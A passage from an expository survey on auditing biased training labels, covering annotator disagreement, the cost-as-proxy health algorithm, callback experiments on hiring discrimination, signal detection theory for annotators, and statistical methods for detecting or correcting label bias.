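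Gupta and colleagues also warn against the "ecological fallacy", the mistake of assuming that every member of a group holds the group's typical view. They compared two versions of their model, one that learns a single label per annotator group for each post and one that learns every member's label. On a hate speech data set, the versions had average F1 scores (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.64 and 0.65, a difference no larger than the variation between training runs. The largest gap in true positive rates between demographic groups was 0.17 for both, compared with 0.23 and 0.29 for two older methods. Modelling groups of annotators therefore seemed to help, while keeping the disagreement inside each group added little. However, both versions give one answer per annotator group, so individual differences had little chance to affect the results.

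### Disagreement within a community

Treating members' labels as correct works best if members agree. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) studied three slurs that some people in the targeted communities have reclaimed as signs of solidarity or pride. The 21 annotators came from Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities. For each slur, six or nine of them judged 100 texts.

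The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Alpha ranged from 0.19 to 0.33 on whether the slur was derogatory. It ranged from 0.17 to 0.20 on whether a moderation program should report the text as hate speech if the author belonged to the community. If the author was an outsider, alpha was about 0.25 for two of the slurs and −0.06 for the slur against Black people.

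That last figure doesn't necessarily mean that the annotators disagreed much. Two annotators might each report 95 of 100 texts but leave out a different five. They would agree on 90 texts, yet kappa would be about −0.05, because two people who report texts that often would agree on about 90 by chance. A low kappa can therefore mean either deep disagreement or near-unanimity, so an auditor should also look at the raw answers.

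Some of the disagreement arose because the annotators knew different things. One took a tweet about wanting a "lemonade moment" as a reference to Beyoncé, while another thought it was nonsense. Other texts used a slur in its British sense of "cigarette". An annotator who misses such a meaning has made a mistake that a better-informed annotator could correct. Interviews with seven of the annotators suggested that personal history also contributed, and more information wouldn't remove that kind of difference.

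Only a comparison of individuals reveals this pattern, because a community's average looks the same whether its members all hold a moderate view or are sharply divided. The sample was small, and the researchers recruited it through networks for people who work in AI, so it can't show how common each view is. But it does show that ratings from three members, as in ModelCitizens, may depend heavily on which three took part.

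Other data sets show that low agreement can have different sources. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports an alpha of 0.27 for a data set of toxic comments and 0.24 for one on the safety of AI conversations. Annotators' demographics helped predict their ratings of toxicity but did little to predict their ratings of safety. Ratings of politeness had a higher alpha, 0.44, and still varied strongly with annotators' race. The auditor therefore can't tell from an agreement score whether to compare groups or individuals.

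### Splits that no group explains

In *Are we chasing ghosts?*, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026) asked whether any grouping of annotators could explain why ratings of a comment were polarised. Their measure of polarisation is 0 when the ratings have a single peak and rises to 1 when they form separate peaks of equal height. For each comment, they searched for a set of at least three annotators whose ratings weren't polarised. If no such set existed, no grouping by gender, race or even an unrecorded trait could fully explain the polarisation.

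They found such comments in two data sets where five or six people had rated most comments. In two others, with about 70 or more ratings per item, they always found a set of annotators that wasn't polarised. Such a set must exist in panels that large, because any 11 annotators using a five-point scale must include three who gave the same rating, and those three may have nothing else in common. Finding one is therefore no evidence that a real social group lies behind each split. Failing to find one in a small panel doesn't prove that the differences are purely personal either, since, as Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos suggest, the relevant group may have had too few members on the panel.

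They compared the polarisation within each real group with that in random groups of the same size. Groups defined by race differed significantly from random groups in three of the four data sets, and groups of men and women did so in two. In the data sets with large panels, these effects were at most 0.13 on a scale from −1 to 1. The group comparisons therefore explained some of the polarisation, but not most of it.

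Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos also show why an auditor shouldn't pool ratings from different comments. If women find one comment toxic and men find another toxic, pooling the ratings hides the effect of gender by making both sexes look evenly divided. Comparing groups comment by comment avoids this but needs more ratings. They estimate that about 20 annotators per comment are enough, and that adding more brings little improvement.

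### Group and individual measures on emotional speech

Chien and Lee applied both kinds of comparison to the same labels in *An Investigation of Group versus Individual Fairness* (2024). They studied programs that learn from listeners' ratings to recognise emotions in speech. One data set, IEMOCAP, contains 5,618 clips of actors in conversation. The other, BIIC-Podcast, contains 61,469 clips from podcasts in Taiwanese Mandarin. In both, each clip's label is its most common rating. The groups in the table are male and female raters, not speakers. A group's consensus is its most common rating for a clip, and "disputed clips" are those on which the men's consensus differed from the women's.

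| | IEMOCAP | BIIC-Podcast |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 2 men, 4 women | 30 men, 59 women |
| Men's consensus matched the voted label | 80.66% | 63.56% |
| Women's consensus matched the voted label | 59.85% | 70.03% |
| Men's consensus matched on disputed clips | 67.72% | 56.22% |
| Women's consensus matched on disputed clips | 32.28% | 43.78% |
| Kappa among all raters | 0.446 | 0.421 |
| Kappa among men | 0.467 | 0.372 |
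| Kappa among women | 0.434 | 0.413 |

In IEMOCAP, the voted label matched the men's ratings far more often than the women's, although women outnumbered men two to one. A smaller group can win the vote if its members agree and the larger group is split. For example, both men might hear anger, while two women hear sadness, one hears anger and one hears no particular emotion. Anger then wins by three votes to two, although the women's most common answer is sadness. Comparing groups of raters reveals this imbalance, but the male group here has only two people.

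In the podcast figures, men matched the voted label more often on the disputed clips, but women matched it more often overall. These results are inconsistent. Both sexes match the label by definition on clips where they agree, so whichever sex matches more often on the disputed clips should also match more often overall. It is safer not to draw conclusions from these figures about whose view prevailed.

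Chien and Lee conclude that gender is the main source of bias in IEMOCAP and that individual differences matter more in the podcasts. The kappa scores only weakly support the first claim. If most disagreement were between men and women, agreement within each sex should be clearly higher than agreement among all raters. In IEMOCAP, kappa was 0.02 higher among men and 0.01 lower among women than among all raters, so individual differences seem important in both data sets.

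They then trained models to ignore the rater's gender. They measured group fairness by the gap in predictions between male and female raters on disputed clips, and individual fairness by the consistency score, using each clip's 20 nearest neighbours. As they used more of the disputed clips to remove information about gender, the group gap shrank and consistency fell, most sharply once they used over 70% of those clips. The loss of consistency was generally below 4% in IEMOCAP but reached about 20% in the podcasts.

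In another test, they divided the disputed data into quarters by the earthmover distance between the two groups, and trained models to close that distance. For neutral speech in the podcasts, consistency was lower in the quarter with the largest distances than in the quarter with the smallest (0.508 versus 0.675), and the group gap was slightly smaller (0.402 versus 0.426). This fits the theorem of Dwork and colleagues, which implies that treating similar people alike may require unequal group outcomes when the groups are far apart. But each quarter contains different clips, which may explain some of the difference.

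These results do not clearly show a trade-off between two kinds of fairness, because the group measure concerns raters and the consistency score concerns clips. A model could become fairer to female raters and less consistent about similar clips without treating any individual rater worse.

### Agreement and accuracy

As with the district's mislabelled applicants, a shared mistake can get a perfect consistency score, and correcting it can lower the score. If a model wrongly labels 21 clips as angry, all of them one another's nearest neighbours, and then corrects ten, it becomes more accurate, but its score drops from 1 to about 0.48. Chien and Lee trained their models on the voted labels, so a fall in consistency could mean that a model has become erratic or has stopped repeating a shared mistake, and their measures can't distinguish the two.

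Their use of kappa as a measure of individual fairness comes from *Inter-Rater Reliability is Individual Fairness* (Räz, 2023). Räz argues that agreement between raters is a special case of treating similar people similarly. Under the Dwork condition, a person is at distance 0 from themselves, so their outcome shouldn't depend on which rater they get. This is a good reason to care about agreement, because if one examiner would pass a candidate and another would fail her, she can reasonably complain whichever examiner is right.

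Räz calls agreement a necessary condition for valid predictions, which leaves open whether raters who agree are correct. Jacobs and Wallach compare this kind of reliability to precision in statistics. Bathroom scales that always read five kilograms too high are reliable in this sense. Jacobs and Wallach add that unreliable results can reflect a real change in the thing measured, so two ratings made at different times can differ without either being wrong.

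Suppose that three annotators label every applicant in the original worked example, and all share the manager's low opinion of the district. They agree completely and mislabel the same 200 qualified people. If someone who judges everyone correctly replaces one of them, kappa between the newcomer and either colleague is 0.8. Average agreement therefore falls, while the majority vote still mislabels all 200 applicants. An auditor who compared the annotators and suspected whoever disagreed most with the others would suspect the only accurate one.

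## What evidence from outside the labels adds

The auditor can clear the accurate annotator only if she learns from another source which applicants were qualified. She might find a second measure of the same people, run an experiment on whoever assigns the labels, or ask an expert she trusts. Statistical methods can also correct or flag labels, but they usually require her to assume something she would prefer to have evidence for.

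### Cost and illness

The clearest case is the health-care algorithm that used cost as a proxy for illness, because researchers obtained records of both. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied this commercial algorithm, which US health systems use to select patients for extra care and which didn't use race. They had risk scores, costs and medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

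| Patients with similar scores | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The scores are close to calibrated for cost but not for illness, since Black patients had about 26% more chronic conditions than white patients with the same score. They also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average than care for white patients with the same number of conditions.

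Comparing the groups without the illness data would have misled the auditor. Black patients had 1.9 active conditions on average, and white patients had 1.2. Black patients made up 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile, which means the algorithm put forward about 4.5% of Black patients and 2.8% of white patients. Black patients' average costs were also higher, at $8,442 compared with $7,540. Without the illness data, the auditor would have concluded that the label exaggerated Black patients' needs if she had assumed that both groups were equally ill, or found nothing wrong if she had accepted costs as a measure of need.

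The illness data also allow comparisons between individuals. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing a white patient above the cutoff with a sicker Black patient below it, and repeated this until the patients on either side were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients above the 97th percentile from 17.7% to 46.5%. In each swap, the healthier of the two patients had the higher score.

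A count of diagnoses can understate illness, because patients who see doctors less often may have conditions that nobody has recorded. If such unrecorded conditions are more common among Black patients, the true gap is larger than the measured one.

Next, the researchers trained three new algorithms in the same way, changing only the label. The table describes the patients each one placed at or above the 97th percentile.

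| Label used in training | Share who were Black | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

All three found patients with high costs and many illnesses, but the share of Black patients nearly doubled from the first to the last. Doctors' review of the original scores had made little difference. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each level of risk, and chance could easily explain that gap.

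The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Training on a mixture of health and cost, without any fairness constraint, reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

### Data sets with two labels

Researchers can also use a second label to test methods for making classifiers fairer. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) uses a data set of 856 school students with both people's predictions of how each student would do and the students' actual results. It treats the predictions as biased labels and the results as less biased ones, while acknowledging that the results are probably still somewhat biased.

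In one study, researchers trained classifiers on people's predictions, with fairness constraints of varying strength. Fairer classifiers were less accurate when scored against those predictions, but more accurate when scored against the actual results. The methods that seemed to offer the best compromise between fairness and accuracy on the biased labels did worse on the actual results, so a developer with only the biased labels might well have picked the wrong method. The study used one small data set, but its label errors came from human judgement, whereas most experiments use errors that researchers planted.

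These students have results regardless of what anyone predicted about them, but an employer has performance records only for the people it hired. In the original worked example, a manager who rejected the 200 mislabelled applicants would have no later evidence about them.

The auditor could instead ask a reliable expert to reassess a random sample of files. In 100 of group B's 700 negative labels, the expert would find about 29 errors, all from the same district, and in 100 of group A's negative labels, none. The auditor would then have good evidence that the 20-point gap between the groups comes at least partly from the labels, and she would know which other files to check.

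### Applications that differ by name

To apply the Dwork condition, we most need two people known to be alike, and an experiment can provide them. Researchers send employers fictitious applications and vary the name to suggest the applicant's race. If two applications differ only in the name, they are at distance 0 by design, and nobody has to agree on a similarity metric.

The Becker Friedman Institute's *A Discrimination Report Card* (2024) describes an early experiment of this kind, in which CVs with names such as Emily and Greg received 50% more callbacks than equivalent CVs with names such as Lakisha and Jamal. Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 large companies for *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*. Distinctively Black names reduced the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points.

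These results are averages, because one pair of applications proves very little. Suppose an employer ignores names and contacts each applicant with a probability of 25%. In about 19% of pairs, it will contact the white applicant and not the Black one by chance. In the larger experiment, the two applications in a pair also differed in more than the name. According to *A Discrimination Report Card* (2023), the researchers gave each fictitious applicant a randomly chosen education and work history, which makes the Black and white applicants alike on average but not within each pair.

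The researchers can also average the results for each company. They sampled 125 vacancies per company and tried to send four pairs of applications to each, or up to 500 pairs per company. If a company contacts 25% of applicants and treats each application independently, its measured gap has a standard error of about 2.7 points. The standard error may be somewhat lower in practice because both applications in a pair go to the same vacancy. Kline and colleagues estimate that the companies' true gaps have a standard deviation of 1.9 points. A company with an average gap would therefore be hard to distinguish from one with no gap, but a gap of eight points would stand out. The Becker Friedman Institute reports that a small number of companies accounted for much of the discrimination.

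The average gap between men and women was not statistically significant, but the companies' gaps had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. Some companies apparently favoured men and others women, so the overall average hid discrimination in both directions.

In *Audits as Evidence*, Kline and Walters (2019) developed methods for detecting discrimination by individual employers. They treat a study as many small experiments, one for each job. An invented example shows how the other experiments can help. Suppose an employer receives four pairs of applications and contacts all four white applicants but none of the Black ones. An employer that ignores names and contacts a quarter of applicants would do this about once in 800 jobs. One that contacts half of white applicants and a tenth of Black applicants would do it about once in 24.

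If a tenth of employers discriminate and the rest ignore names, there is a 79% chance that this employer discriminates. If only one in a hundred discriminates, the chance is 25%. This employer's replies are the same in both cases, so a conclusion about it depends partly on how other employers behave.

These experiments test how employers treat new applications, not whether their old records are correct. If a company has a large gap, the auditor has good reason to distrust its past decisions as training labels, but she doesn't learn which past applicants it misjudged. She could use the same design to run an attribute-flip test on the annotators who produce the labels, by adding pairs of invented files to their work.

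### Separating skill from strictness

An auditor who has expert answers for some real files can check the annotators directly. In the panel where two annotators shared a prejudice against the district, the newcomer would match every expert answer, while the other two would get all the mislabelled applicants wrong.

Error rates alone don't show why an annotator makes mistakes. An annotator who marks too many harmless posts as bullying may be bad at recognising bullying, or may need very little evidence before calling something bullying. Bakalar and colleagues recommend separating these two explanations with signal detection theory, a model from psychology.

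The model assumes that each post gives the annotator an impression of some strength. For harmless posts, the strengths follow a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For bullying posts, the curve has the same width but a mean of d′ (pronounced "dee-prime"), so a higher d′ means the annotator distinguishes the two kinds of post more easily. The annotator marks a post as bullying if its strength is above a threshold t. The false positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate (FNR) then determine both numbers:

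t = Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR)

d′ = t − Φ⁻¹(FNR)

Here Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a position on the standard normal curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1, because 84% of the curve lies below 1. If φ is the share of posts that really are bullying, the chance that a post exactly at the threshold is bullying is

implied threshold = 1 / (1 + [(1 − φ)/φ] × exp(d′²/2 − t × d′))

A low implied threshold means that the annotator is strict. In this invented example, 20% of each group's posts are bullying:

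| | FPR | FNR | t | d′ | Implied threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts by group A | 16% | 16% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 20% |
| Posts by group B, if the annotator is stricter | 31% | 7% | 0.5 | 2.0 | 8% |
| Posts by group B, if the annotator is less skilled | 31% | 31% | 0.5 | 1.0 | 20% |

In both versions of group B, the annotator wrongly marks 31% of harmless posts. The stricter annotator recognises bullying as well for group B as for group A, but marks group B's posts on much weaker evidence. The less skilled annotator applies the same standard to both groups, but misses more bullying and wrongly marks more harmless posts for group B.

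Bakalar and colleagues prefer to compare implied thresholds instead of error rates. Suppose 40% of group B's posts are bullying and the annotator's error rates are 16% for both groups. The annotator's labels satisfy equalised odds, but the implied threshold is 40% for group B and only 20% for group A, so the annotator is more lenient towards the group that bullies more. They argue that the implied thresholds should be equal if a mistake is equally harmful whichever group it affects.

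Bakalar and colleagues also object that obviously harmless posts, such as birthday greetings, affect error rates without revealing any bias. Their own method reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If group A doubled its number of harmless posts by adding greetings that nobody could mistake for bullying, its FPR would fall to 8%. Because the harmless posts would no longer follow a single normal curve, the implied threshold would also fall, from 20% to 17%, even though the annotator hadn't changed. They acknowledge that the model gives wrong results when posts fall into distinct clusters, such as obviously harmless, obviously bullying and ambiguous.

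A low d′ is also hard to interpret. The posts may be difficult to judge, or the annotator may not care about mistakes that affect this group and may rush through its posts. The method also depends on the expert, since an annotator who shares the expert's prejudice will appear to have none.

### Correcting labels without a second source

Several methods try to correct for biased labels when no better labels are available. Jiang and Nachum keep the labels but change how much each record counts in training. Their method trains a classifier, measures how far it violates a chosen fairness criterion, changes the weights to reduce the violation, and trains again. For demographic parity, this could mean giving more weight to group B's positive labels and less to its negative ones. They prove that, with the right weights, training on the biased labels is equivalent to training on the true ones if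 the true labels satisfy the criterion and the biased labels differ from them no more than the unfairness requires.

So the method uses the chosen criterion in place of evidence about the labels. Jiang and Nachum tested it on standard data sets with only one set of labels, and on pictures of digits after changing some of the labels themselves. The method fails on the worked example because the district has no positive labels, which is also why Blum and Stangl's reweighting fails there.

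In *FAIRLABEL*, Sengamedu and Pham train a model on the advantaged group only, apply it to the disadvantaged group, and change a negative label to positive wherever the model predicts a positive one. The method resembles situation testing but uses a model instead of the nearest neighbours from the other group. It assumes that the advantaged group's labels are sound and that the same features indicate merit in both groups.

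In the worked example, nobody in group A comes from the district, so the model can't learn to penalize people for coming from there. If the other features are enough to identify who is qualified, it corrects all 200 labels. An optional second step trains a model on the disadvantaged group and changes some of the advantaged group's positive labels to negative. If that step were used alone in the swapped example, the model would learn from group B that North College graduates are unqualified, and would then wrongly change the labels of the 100 qualified North graduates in group A to negative.

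Sengamedu and Pham report that, on artificial data with planted bias, their method's corrections were right 86.7% of the time, compared with 71.9% for a model trained on both groups. Their method also made slightly more wrong changes. On Adult, German credit and COMPAS, they could measure only the ratio between the two groups' rates of positive predictions, which moved closer to equality. Relabelling the wrong people would also narrow the gap, so this result isn't evidence that they corrected the right labels.

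### Modelling how the errors arise

A measurement model treats the true label as an unknown quantity and describes how the true label produces the recorded one. Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, tested this approach on a naturally occurring label error, undiagnosed diabetes. They used a US health survey that recorded both self-reported diagnoses and blood sugar. They built the model from the diagnoses and checked it against the blood tests.

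Earlier research estimated that 29% of diabetics without health insurance are undiagnosed, compared with 16% of those with insurance. If 10% of each group had diabetes, the records would show the disease in 7.1% of uninsured people and 8.4% of insured people. An auditor who knows the two rates of missed diagnosis can calculate the true base rates from the records without assuming that they are equal.

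The model of Mikhaeil and colleagues does this while also using each person's other characteristics. It gives everyone an unobserved severity, u. A person has diabetes if u is at least 0, but has a diagnosis only if

u − t − e ≥ 0

where t is an extra threshold that depends on insurance, and e is a small positive amount that varies from person to person. Uninsured people have a higher t because they need more severe symptoms before a doctor diagnoses them. The model also assumes that nobody has a mistaken diagnosis.

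Models trained directly on the diagnoses underestimated the risk of diabetes. Including insurance status made their predictions worse, because uninsured people have fewer diagnoses and a model that uses insurance status therefore predicts that they are healthier. The measurement model's predictions closely matched those of a model trained on the blood tests. But the researchers relied on the earlier research for the values of t, because the diagnoses alone could not have supplied them. The measurement model also gives each person only a probability, so it takes a blood test to find out which negative labels are wrong.

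Mikhaeil and colleagues also simulated arrests as a proxy for crime. Their model predicted criminal behaviour almost as well as one trained on the true outcomes, but they had given it nearly correct information about how policing, crime and arrests were related. When they gave it the wrong relationship between policing and crime, its errors again depended on how heavily the police patrolled a person's neighbourhood. They note that nobody can observe the true crime rate, so in practice any assumption about that relationship would be untestable. A sensitivity analysis would at least show how much the predictions depend on it.

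### Tracing mistakes back to training labels

Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, start from a model's mistakes and look for the labels that caused them. An influence function estimates how the model's error on one test example, k, would change if one training example, j, counted slightly more:

influence of j on k ≈ −∇L(k) · H⁻¹ · ∇L(j)

The model's loss, L, measures its error. The term ∇L(j) describes how changing each of the model's parameters would affect the loss on example j, and ∇L(k) does the same for k. H describes how the average training loss curves around the trained model's parameters. A positive score means the training example makes the mistake worse. The researchers averaged each training example's scores over all the misclassified test examples, then flagged the training examples with the highest averages.

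The first test of the method used handwritten fours and nines from MNIST, a standard set of digit images. A random 20% of the nines, about 1,190 images, were relabelled as fours. At one cutoff, the method flagged almost 90% of the wrong labels and only 0.4% of the correct ones, so about 96% of the flagged images had wrong labels.

The method was less successful on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays. The researchers changed 20% of the positive labels for pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, to negative. Wrong labels tended to have higher scores, but many correct labels scored highly too. For one misclassified X-ray, three of the ten most harmful training examples had wrong labels. This alone is weak evidence that the method finds wrong labels, because ten random examples would include at least three wrong labels about 7% of the time if 10% of all the training labels were wrong,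 and about 32% of the time if 20% were wrong. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that their approximation may partly explain the weaker results, since for CheXpert they calculated H only for the network's last layer.

Both tests used artificial errors, scattered at random within one class of image. More importantly, the researchers changed only the training labels, so they could identify the model's mistakes by comparing its predictions with correct test labels. An auditor whose test labels come from the same prejudiced manager can't do this. Model 1 matches every recorded label, so she would have no misclassified applicants to trace. If an expert reassessed even a few dozen applicants from the district, this would reveal some of model 1's rejections as mistakes, and the auditor could begin tracing them back to the training labels.
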